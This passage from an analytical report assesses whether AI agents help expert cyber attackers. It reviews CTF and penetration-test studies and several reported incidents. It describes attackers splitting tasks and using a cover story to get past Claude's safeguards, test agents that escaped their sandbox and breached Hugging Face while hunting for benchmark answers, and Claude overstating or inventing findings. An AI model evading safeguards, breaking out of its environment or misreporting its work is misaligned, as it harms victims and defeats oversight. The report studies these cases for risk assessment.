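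Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. These figures may understate the gain in speed, because AI could have helped some slower people finish instead of giving up. Refusals held people back. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

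The trial left out expert offensive researchers because AISI wanted to study attackers below that level, so it cannot test the chaining argument's claim about experts. It does give a hint about who benefits most. Technical participants gained less than novices on the easiest chain, whereas the argument implies that skilled people should gain more. However, technical participants may have had less room to improve on an easy task.

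### The same challenges with an agent

A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the operator did little except step in when a process hung.

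Three things had changed since the trial:

- **The model.** Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were newer than any model in the trial.
- **The interface.** Participants in the trial had used chatbots, so they had to carry out the attack themselves. Claude Code runs commands and reads the results.
- **The person's role.** Participants had eight hours in which to choose each step, carry it out and judge the result. In the retest, the agent did all of this.

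All three changed together, so the retest does not show how much each one mattered. It was also less controlled than the trial. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money.

Based on the retest, an expert would add little except speed on these particular chains. But the targets were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

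### Students and agents with the same models

A live competition helps separate the three changes, because the people and agents in it had the same models. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied a 24-hour CTF, held on a university campus, with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and only three rated their own CTF skills highly enough to count as experts. Participants had a chat assistant that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5.

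Tang and colleagues also tested four autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same three models, and allowed up to three attempts at each challenge. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each agent solved. The NYU agent's points are the total value of the challenges it solved.

| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Points with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 | 4,900 |
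| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 | 4,600 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3,000 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 900 |

The proprietary agent would have placed second against the human teams after running for about four hours. Switching its model from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 quadrupled the number of challenges it solved. Switching from the Cybench agent to the proprietary one, with Sonnet 4.5 running both, also quadrupled the number solved. Either the newer model or the agent software could therefore explain a large part of the improvement in RAND's retest.

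The person's role also mattered, since most human teams scored lower than the best agents. Before the competition, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the model to solve it. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought these participants were doing little more than relaying commands and output between the model and the computer.

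Poor prompts and missing context often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. Among tasks with a known outcome, participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% and those with less in 27%. Security knowledge also helped. Skilled competitors told the model what they suspected and gave it error messages and test results it could not otherwise see. Less skilled competitors spent a long time following wrong ideas, as the agents did.

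A chatbot needs some of this help only because it gets all its information about the target from the person. An agent with its own terminal receives error messages directly, so an expert's advantage over a novice may be smaller with an agent than with a chatbot, even if the model is no better at planning. Adding a person can even worsen results. In biology, too, novices with language models often did worse than the models alone, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

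People with little experience of AI also ran into more refusals. Their conversations contained 91% of the errors that Tang and colleagues attribute to safeguards. If experts avoid most refusals, RAND's trial provides little evidence of how much safeguards would slow them down.

### What steering added to the best agent

Tang and colleagues also ran a small test of whether a skilled person working with an agent does far better than the agent alone. They asked the developers of the proprietary agent to retry the five challenges it had failed. The developers could watch the agent work and step in, a setup the researchers call "pair hacking". Together, the developers and the agent solved two of the five, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700, enough for first place.

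With the developers' help, the agent solved 14 challenges instead of 12, or about 1.2 times as many. The developers rescued two of five failures, a rate of 0.4. That is half the rescue rate of 0.8 used in the earlier calculations, though those concerned single steps. Judging by the points, the two must have been an easy challenge and a medium one, so the agent still failed one of the two hard challenges with help. There was no control group in which the agent simply tried again, although it had already been allowed three attempts. The developers also knew their agent better than an outside expert would.

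Tang and colleagues describe one of the two rescues in detail. The agent had to analyse a program with a graphical interface, but its environment had no display, and it used its whole budget trying to make the program run. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look more widely through the code. Getting the agent to give up on an approach that wasn't working is chaining, but supplying the file was not, and anyone with the right access could have done it.

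The case partly fits the chaining argument, because a few short interventions were enough. However, the total gain was modest on a set of puzzles where the agent already solved 71% by itself. The gain might be larger on a long attack.

### Why a flag does not show who earned it

The effect of steering in that test can be worked out because the agent had first attempted the challenges alone. A CTF usually leaves only the flag as a record. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* that the same flag can result from the model's ability, a person's steering or the way the two divided the work. They therefore required teams in the competitions they organised to submit their conversations with the model or complete records of what their agents did.

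Entries are classed as autonomous, human-in-the-loop or hybrid. In human-in-the-loop entries, people talk to a model and usually run the tools themselves. In hybrid entries, an agent works on its own and people step in when it is stuck.

The records revealed mistakes that could not be seen from the flags alone. In one supposedly autonomous entry, a person's prompt had named the target's weaknesses and explained how to exploit them. The organisers treated the entry as invalid, because counting it would have credited the agent with the person's work and overstated its autonomous score.

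The opposite mistake would be to credit human steering for a flag when the person had barely steered the agent. Xi and colleagues had an AI model classify 48 human-in-the-loop conversations, and in 29 of them the person left both the search for the weakness and the planning to the agent. These conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. Two human reviewers checked 15 of the classifications and agreed with 12.

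In the main 2025 competition, teams had ten days to solve 16 challenges and could choose how to work. The 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved an average of 2.7 challenges, the two autonomous teams 5.5, and the three hybrid teams 7.7. The hybrid teams solved 1.4 times as many as the autonomous teams, a difference in the direction the chaining argument predicts.

This is weak evidence because there were so few teams. The autonomous teams solved 5 and 6 challenges, and the hybrid teams solved 5, 9 and 9, so the two teams that solved 9 account for the whole difference. Hybrid teams did better at reverse engineering, where the autonomous teams solved nothing, but worse on web challenges. Xi and colleagues warn that a team's choice of method probably reflects its experience and engineering skill, so the results do not show that the method caused the higher scores.

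### AI-assisted and human-only teams at NeuroGrid

A much larger competition, NeuroGrid, compared people with and without AI on 36 challenges over 72 hours in November 2025. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams attempted at least one challenge. Hack The Box organised the competition and sells cybersecurity training.

The solve rate of AI-assisted teams was 3.2 times that of human-only teams. The ratio was smaller among better teams, at 2.84 in the top quarter of each group, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top twentieth. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

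The 3.2 figure makes the typical advantage look larger than it was. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, so a challenge that 4% of AI-assisted teams and 1% of human-only teams solved would count as a fourfold advantage. Also, more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with about a quarter of the AI-assisted teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7.

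The top 5% of teams matter most here because they probably include the most experts. In this group, AI-assisted teams were about four times as fast as human-only teams on the challenges they solved. If the two sets of teams were equally skilled, AI helped experts solve moderately more challenges and work much faster. That would match Irregular's expectation that experts mainly gain throughput.

But the two groups may not have been equally skilled. Nobody randomly assigned teams to use AI, and Hack The Box ranked each group separately. A twentieth of 120 teams is only six, and if those six included people who build security agents for a living, their results would partly reflect their own ability and preparation. The teams without AI could also have been more skilled, since the very best human hackers may have preferred to compete without it.

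Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Sources disagree about the average speed across all teams. Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams were 43% faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower.

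AI-assisted teams had their largest advantage on medium-difficulty challenges, at 3.89 times, and it fell to 2.97 times on hard ones. Three challenges were not solved by any AI-assisted team. Hack The Box attributes this partly to hard challenges requiring creative chaining of exploits. But the people overseeing these teams' agents could in principle have done that chaining. Either they could not do it, or something else made the challenges hard.

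It is also unclear how much the people did. Hack The Box says that humans remained in the loop, but Tang and colleagues describe NeuroGrid as an AI-only competition. Their proprietary agent came from one of NeuroGrid's top teams and can run without human help. NeuroGrid had no separate group of autonomous agents to compare against, so it cannot show whether human steering improved the results.

### Ten professionals and an agent on a university network

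The study with the most clearly expert participants is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) paid ten security professionals to look for weaknesses in a university's real computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines, and compared them with several autonomous agents, including their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps notes and a task list, and assigns work to other models that run in parallel. A separate component checks the findings.

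Lin and colleagues awarded points for each valid finding's technical complexity and severity. They counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work, to match the time the professionals had.

| Participant | Valid findings | Complexity | Severity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 67.4 | 44 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 41.2 | 54 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 45.0 | 45 | 90.0 |
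| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 24.2 | 29 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 12.6 | 26 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 12.4 | 13 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 7.4 | 12 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The other professional had studied the network from outside before the ten-hour test began. Each agent ran only once in each configuration, so the exact ranking could be partly due to luck.

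The results support the idea that the models of 2025 had trouble with long attacks. On the large network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored 2.7 times as many points as CyAgent, a simpler agent using the same model. On short CTF challenges, the two were almost equal, at 48.6% and 45.9%. ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge to the model, but like PentestGPT it does part of the chaining, by helping the model plan, keep track of its work and run for longer. This help evidently mattered on the large network and hardly at all on short tasks.

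After finding a weakness, the best professionals were more likely than ARTEMIS to use it to get further into the network. ARTEMIS tended to report the weakness at once and move on. On one system, it reported minor flaws and missed a much more serious one.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether hints would help ARTEMIS find weaknesses it had missed. They chose four that professionals had found, and gave the GPT-5 version five levels of hints for each. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, two with each of the two middle levels, one with one of the two vaguest levels, and none with the other. Because it found each weakness at least once, Lin and colleagues conclude that its main problem was recognising weaknesses rather than exploiting them.

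An expert who can point to the right place could therefore help such an agent a lot. But recognising a weakness differs from linking steps, and the people who wrote these hints already knew the answer, whereas an expert in a new network would have to find the right place first. The agent also had only one attempt at each level, which may explain why more help did not always improve the result.

People and agents missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. One professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS could send another model to investigate while it continued its own work.

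A professional working with ARTEMIS might therefore find more than either would alone. The study cannot show how much more, because Lin and colleagues compared people with agents and did not combine them. The test was also easier than a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about it and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. But ten hours is short for this work, since most penetration tests last one to two weeks.

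### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave the same long attack to experts alone, agents alone and experts working with those agents, as a test of both claims about the pair would require. The closest are two studies of a single step, reverse engineering, which used the same two small programs.

In the earlier study, *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts and measured how much each person understood about a program per unit of time. They found that help from a language model raised this rate by about 98% for novices, which brought them level with experts. The improvement for experts was negligible.

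In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) then gave the two programs to nine models working alone. They scored each model on seven points of understanding per program. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored high enough on both programs for the researchers to rule out, statistically, that these models were more than one point worse than the best people from the earlier study.

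On this step, a model helped experts only a little, and the strongest models now do about as well as the best people. If whole attacks were like this step, both claims about the pair would be false. But the experts in the first study had older models than those Doria and colleagues tested, and nobody has measured experts working with the newer ones. A test of one step also cannot show how much an expert and a model would help each other when the hard part is linking many steps.

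| Study | People | People alone | People with AI | Agents alone | Whole attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues, with the retest | Below expert level | Yes | Yes | Newer models only | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | Mostly students | Not separated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xi and colleagues | Mostly students | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hack The Box | All levels | Yes | Yes | No | No |
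| Lin and colleagues | Professionals | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Basque and colleagues and Doria and colleagues | Novices and experts | Yes | Yes | Newer models only | No |

Cost is probably one reason the comparison is missing. Suppose an agent completes a range 60% of the time and an expert's help raises that to 90%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 30 attempts in each group. At about 20 hours per attempt on The Last Ones, the experts working alone would need about 600 hours, which would cost $120,000 at the rate Lin and colleagues paid ($2,000 for ten hours). The two groups that include people would also need about 60 different experts, because an expert who has already been through a network knows the way.

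The range would have to be hard enough that the agent often fails. Agents working alone should have the same token budget as those working with an expert. A fourth group, in which a non-expert can only tell the agent to keep going or try something else, would show how much of the improvement requires expertise.

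## Who did the planning in reported real attacks?

Unlike a test, a real attack can't be rerun with and without an expert's help, so investigators have to work out afterwards who chose each step. Four cases have enough public detail to attempt this. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a spying group used Claude. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human attacker. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack that took less than ten hours. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from the company's threat intelligence group, covers a system that turned software updates into attacks without human involvement.

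A person who plans an attack chooses what to try next and changes course when something fails, while a person who only approves accepts or rejects what the agent proposes. If the attack would have gone the same way with a rule that always answers yes in the person's place, the person was not doing the chaining.

| Case | What people set up | What people decided during the attack | What investigators could observe |
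|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Targets, attack software and a cover story | Whether to exploit a weakness, use stolen logins and take data | The attackers' use of Claude |
| Hugging Face | A hacking test | Nobody directed the attack | The victim's logs and OpenAI's own records |
| Ransomware attack | Objectives and AI agents | "Consequential decisions", not specified | Traces in the network and the attacker's own account |
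| Google's case | A system with a fixed sequence of steps | Nothing during the break-in, according to Google | An exposed server with code, settings and stolen data |

### The espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it describes as Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code and mostly ordinary, open-source security tools. Once they had given the framework a target, agents looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen logins on other systems and sorted the data they found.

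Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. People decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen logins to go further into a network, and which data to take and keep. In one typical sequence, the model worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. In another, the model spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the final approval. People accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples.

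The operators seem to have done much more approving than planning, because the model presented findings and recommendations and they responded. But ten minutes is long enough for an operator to tell an agent that it is working on the wrong machine, and that one message among thousands might decide whether the attack succeeds. Anthropic does not report how often the operators rejected a recommendation or changed the plan. That count would reveal more about who chained the steps than the 80–90% figure, which measures the share of the labour.

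The figure is based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At the busiest times there were several operations per second, far too many for a person to direct one by one. This is good evidence that the AI carried out the steps, but weaker evidence about who chose them, since a person can write a plan once and have software send thousands of requests.

Anthropic's account of the framework also leaves it partly unclear who did the planning. Anthropic says the framework used Claude to break complex attacks into small tasks for other copies of the model. But it also describes Claude as the engine inside a larger automated system, whose "orchestration logic" tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. If that logic was ordinary code, the people who wrote it had supplied part of the chaining in advance, much as Kettle did when he built the HTTP Terminator.

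Within a phase, the model linked some steps without a person telling it how. It worked out which services each stolen login gave access to, and used the logins to map the network.

The attackers also had a reason to hide the full plan from Claude. They told it that they worked for security firms and gave it tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Claude could not plan the whole attack when it was shown only parts of it. The attackers may therefore have done some of the planning themselves to get past Claude's safeguards, so their planning does not show that Claude would have planned badly.

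Claude's errors are better evidence that the attacks needed people. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It reported logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic writes that the attackers had to check every result carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking results is a different task from chaining steps, but a false result can break a chain, as it did in the experiment by Mamun and colleagues. Anthropic does not say where the unsuccessful intrusions stopped, which would be useful to know.

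Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale" and listed the points at which people gave their approval. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) nevertheless called it a "fully automated cyberattack".

### An attack that nobody ordered

The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest case of a model chaining the steps of an attack itself, because nobody intended the attack. OpenAI was testing its models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to Fortune (2026), the models looked for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's staff had supplied the test and its goal, but not the target of the attack or the steps to reach it. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI as saying that several models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released.

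*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents first got out of their test environment through an outside software dependency that the environment allowed, which gave them a path to the internet. The first recovered action dates from 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they got in through a malicious dataset, gained higher privileges and moved through Hugging Face's internal systems.

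Investigators recovered records of 17,613 actions that the agents took over about four and a half days, averaging nearly three a minute. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. They had to link many steps in a working company's network, where nobody had planted a route for them. This supports the range results, in which the strongest models completed whole attacks alone.

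The intrusion shows that an expert was not necessary, but it does not show how much one would have added. A success rate also cannot be estimated from a single case. The agents had some advantages over an ordinary attacker. OpenAI had loosened the models' limits on cyber work, and its technical report on the incident concludes that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The timing may also have helped. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

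Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible before it knew whose model it was. OpenAI later came forward and confirmed this, so investigators can apparently recognise an agent from its actions at least some of the time. But Hugging Face's logs might not have shown occasional advice from a person, so it took OpenAI's account of the test to rule out a human attacker.

### Ten hours inside a company

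*AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (eSecurity Planet, 8 September 2026) describes a ransomware attack in which a person directed the AI agents. Unit 42, the incident response team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, investigated the attack. The agents mapped the company's internal systems, collected passwords from its code and took over administrator accounts. They then used the company's AI services to continue the attack. They also tried to plant a backdoor in the code that sets up the company's cloud systems, but a rule protecting that code from unapproved changes stopped them.

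Unit 42 writes that the agents acted, evaluated the results and "re-planned in real time". It also says, in a diagram caption, that the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. Both descriptions can be true, but they leave open who did most of the chaining, because Unit 42 does not list those decisions or say how long the attacker spent on them. The attacker was planning if the decisions included which system to attack next, but the agents did nearly all of the chaining if the decisions concerned only whether to steal data or demand a ransom.

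Some of the evidence about the AI came from the attacker, who said during the ransom negotiations that they had used leading models and specialised attack agents. An extortionist has a reason to seem formidable, so this claim deserves little trust by itself, but traces in the network support it. Unit 42 found calls to several models at once, scripts that AI had probably written, and structured files that passed information between agents and sessions. These files do the same job as PentestGPT's task tree. Claude also kept structured notes on what it had found and done in the espionage campaign.

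Unit 42 estimates that the same work would normally take human operators about two weeks. If that means 80 working hours, the attacker was at least eight times as fast with AI. The fifth premise needs this comparison between a skilled person with and without a model, but Unit 42 only estimated the time without one and does not show how. The gain was mainly in speed, since the attack did not need a new kind of flaw or exceptional skill. Unit 42 credits an attacker who knew how to deploy agents effectively, but that expertise could have gone into preparing the agents before the attack rather than correcting them during it.

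### What Google meant by fully automated

Google's analysts reported an automated attack on 16 November, but the part they described was short. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that the system, called exploit_agent, compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update and used several language models to infer which flaw the update had fixed. It then drafted an exploit and ran it automatically to attack sites that had not yet installed the update.

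*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", but the sentence it quotes from Google refers only to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, similarly said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attacker had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. The server also held scripts for exploring a network and guessing passwords after a break-in, but their presence does not show whether an agent or a person ran them.

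Three steps are not much of a test of chaining. By the compounding formula, an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps completes a three-step attack 73% of the time, compared with 3% for 32 steps. Whoever designed the system had also done part of the planning by fixing the order of the steps. And an attacker who tries many websites can succeed despite failing on most of them, but one who wants to get into a particular company needs that attack to work. Humans can also do the planning by writing instructions for agents. In another campaign Google investigated, according to ITPro, an attacker gave agents ready-made playbooks and used them to steal login details on a large scale in under six hours.

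Investigators found exploit_agent on an exposed server, along with its settings and data stolen from victims. Based on the data, the operator appeared to be most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Even when code and settings show that a system can run without approval, they don't rule out that someone intervened in a particular break-in. Google did not disclose how many organisations the attacker had breached (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

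Other findings from Google fit the chaining argument better. Riley reports that attackers used publicly available agents to automate separate steps of live intrusions, including one against the American aerospace sector. People may well have linked those steps. Individual steps were not always reliable either. After the developers of PHP, a widely used programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

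### Which attacks investigators get to see

Attacks that run without supervision are probably overrepresented among the known cases. Riley reports that unrestricted agents are noisy, which makes them easier to detect. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that defenders detect half of all unsupervised attacks and a tenth of those in which an expert keeps the agent quiet. If both kinds were equally common, five out of six detected attacks would be unsupervised. The exposed server also suggests that its operator was careless, and a more skilled operator might not have left any evidence to find.

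The evidence available to investigators also depends on who they are. Anthropic could observe only the attackers' use of Claude, so it would have missed any planning they did on paper, among themselves or with another company's model. It would see nothing of an attacker who ran an open-weight model on private computers.

Security companies also benefit when an attack sounds unprecedented. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's AI defence product, and Unit 42 ends its account by advertising a similar service. Google's title is stronger than its own rating of the threat. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, reports that Google rated the threat "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

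Anthropic's interests were more mixed. It used the espionage case to argue that defenders need AI, but also had to admit that attackers had misused its product. Its account of Claude's invented findings makes the model look less capable, so that account is easier to believe than the claims that the campaign was the first of its kind.

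## When does the argument claim too much?

Even if a model is bad at chaining the steps of an attack and an expert can help, AI has not necessarily made the expert much more dangerous. The argument may rest on comparing the expert and model together with the wrong baseline, or cheap computing may be able to do the expert's part. An advantage on one target can also nearly disappear across hundreds of targets, and some experts make a capable agent perform worse.

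### Six times what?

Suppose an expert working alone breaks into 40% of a set of networks, an agent alone breaks into 10%, and the two together break into 60% (these figures are invented). The pair succeeds six times as often as the agent alone, so an expert gets six times as much out of the model. But the expert already succeeded 40% of the time, so AI added 20 percentage points and made the expert 1.5 times as successful. It would therefore be wrong to say that the model makes an expert six times as dangerous.

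The sixfold figure also depends heavily on how weak the agent is on its own. If the agent alone had managed only 1%, the same pair would look 60 times as good but would do no more harm.

Some of the 20 points may not come from collaboration. If the expert and the agent attacked each network separately and their successes were independent, at least one would succeed 46% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.9). Working together would then account for only the remaining 14 points.

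A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know what a skilled person could do both with it and without it. A defender of the chaining argument could fairly reply that the developer has only the autonomous score of 10%, which is misleading because a skilled person with the model can reach 60%. But the 60% doesn't show how much that person could do without the model.

A better defense of the argument is that the agent can save the expert time. Suppose the expert spends 20 hours on each network alone and 5 hours with the agent. In 100 hours, the expert alone attacks 5 networks and breaks into 2, while the pair attacks 20 and breaks into 12. This time the baseline is the expert alone, and the agent still increases the number of break-ins sixfold. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence. Comparing success rates without a time limit can therefore understate the benefit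 to an expert, even though using the wrong baseline can exaggerate it.

### Could more computing replace the expert?

An expert who redirects a failed agent gives it another chance with better instructions. Wei and colleagues tested how much of this an agent can do for itself. They used a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, on puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. They tried five kinds of improvement, none of which needed a human expert or a stronger model:

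- making more attempts
- letting each attempt run longer
- having the model rewrite its prompt after a failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign its own workflow

On the 36 test puzzles, the model succeeded in 58% of single attempts. With eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, Wei and colleagues improved this score by more than 40%, to above 80%. The most effective method was rewriting the prompt: the model read the record of its last failure and added advice for the next attempt, much as an expert might. Longer runs also helped, but the agent sometimes kept repeating the same command.

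The comparison makes the cheap methods look slightly better than they are, because the 58% is for one attempt and the improved score allows several. Allowing several attempts is reasonable when an attacker can start again freely, for instance when analysing a program on their own computer. Wei and colleagues call other targets stateful, meaning that they retain the effects of earlier actions, as a login page does when it locks an account after several failures. Most network intrusions involve stateful targets, where the attacker may have only one chance and a small budget helps less.

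Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *CyberEvolver*, using four newer open-weight models. After each failed run, their system summarises the record, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites parts of the scaffold, such as the agent's strategy or its library of techniques. It produces several variants, keeps the most promising and repeats, with up to 16 runs per target. They tested it on CTFs, simulated penetration tests and known software flaws.

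Giving the original agent 16 attempts instead of 4 raised its success rate by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The self-revising agent had a success rate 13.6 points higher than the original achieved in 16 attempts. On one puzzle that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, the original agent used up its budget on a dead end, but a later version found the right approach and finished in 18 steps. Here software noticed the dead end, which is one of the main things an expert is supposed to contribute.

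Fan and colleagues' system also beat six agents designed by people, although those had only four attempts at each target. Beating a human-designed agent is not the same as beating an agent steered by a live expert, so the experiment does not show that self-revision is as good as expert steering. It does show that if we compare an expert-steered agent with one that gets a single try, or even 16 identical tries, we may credit the expert with something that more computing could supply.

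The chaining argument has a good defence against both experiments, which let the agent start again and gave it reliable feedback on whether it had succeeded. A real intruder often has neither advantage, so an expert who can prevent a mistake may be worth far more than software that learns from it. Attackers could practise on a copy of the target, as Wei and colleagues suggest, but building an accurate copy of a company's network takes information and possibly expertise.

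Wei and colleagues also point out that self-improvement needs no expert knowledge, so less sophisticated attackers can benefit too. If more computing can raise a low score, that score is not evidence that the danger comes mainly from experts.

### A model that could plan but not execute

A model that fails a long attack may need help carrying out the steps rather than planning them. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) gave models help with execution and found that they could often plan well enough. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Each contained critical assets, such as sensitive data or important machines, that the agent had to reach.

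Incalmo is a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chooses among five kinds of high-level task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information and copying out data. Ordinary programs written by people then turn each task into commands. Incalmo also records what the attacker has found and can suggest routes to a target. Anthropic compares it to a translator that turns the model's ideas into commands.

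With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one critical asset on 37 of the 40 networks. Without it, the model reached one on only 3, even though a security expert had helped write its prompt. This was a generous standard, because reaching one asset in any of five attempts was enough. Even with Incalmo, Sonnet 4 obtained all the assets on only 9 networks. But it reached at least one asset in every attempt on 28 networks, so luck doesn't explain most of its success.

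Singer and colleagues had first examined how agents failed without the layer. Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of the agent's commands were irrelevant to the goal, which is a planning problem. Agents also carried out 6–41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. An expert who supplied only a plan would not have fixed those execution errors.

They then removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered, using ten models on ten networks. Without the network record and suggested routes, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Without the high-level tasks, no model succeeded on any network, even with the record and the routes. In this experiment, help with carrying out tasks mattered more than help with remembering and planning.

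A defender of the chaining argument can object that the line between executing and chaining is partly arbitrary. When Singer and colleagues took away the high-level tasks, they left the models 19 smaller ready-made actions. The models still had to combine these actions, so they may have failed at chaining on a small scale. The high-level tasks also make planning easier, because the model has fewer decisions to make and fewer options for each.

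The objection is a good one, and planning problems remained with the full system. On the three networks where Sonnet 4 failed, it did not seem to take into account that scanning from inside a network can reveal machines invisible from outside. It also sometimes stopped after reaching one asset, although Incalmo could have shown it more routes. Even so, experts supplied Incalmo's execution, as software, and the model did most of the planning, which is the reverse of what the chaining argument predicts.

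### What newer models did without the layer

Later models needed less of this help. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. With only standard tools, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own computer, decided its environment was too restricted and gave up without finding the target. With Incalmo, it completed the attack. Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack with only standard tools in 2 of 5 attempts. But on 5 of the 9 ranges Anthropic tried, it made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

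Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 3.5 could reason strategically when software handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge to act on its own. Sonnet 4.5's improvement fits this explanation. In a passage quoted in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026), Anthropic says the model recognised a publicised flaw at once and wrote code to exploit it without looking it up. But Sonnet 3.5 also gave up too early, so Sonnet 4.5's persistence may also have helped.

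By May 2026, leading models could take over an easy network with only very simple software. *Cochise* (2026) describes a minimal scaffold tested on a practice network with common Windows weaknesses, much like the network of a badly maintained small company. Each of two leading models took over all three parts of the network in 3 of 5 runs. *Cochise* attributes this ability to the models rather than to the scaffold.

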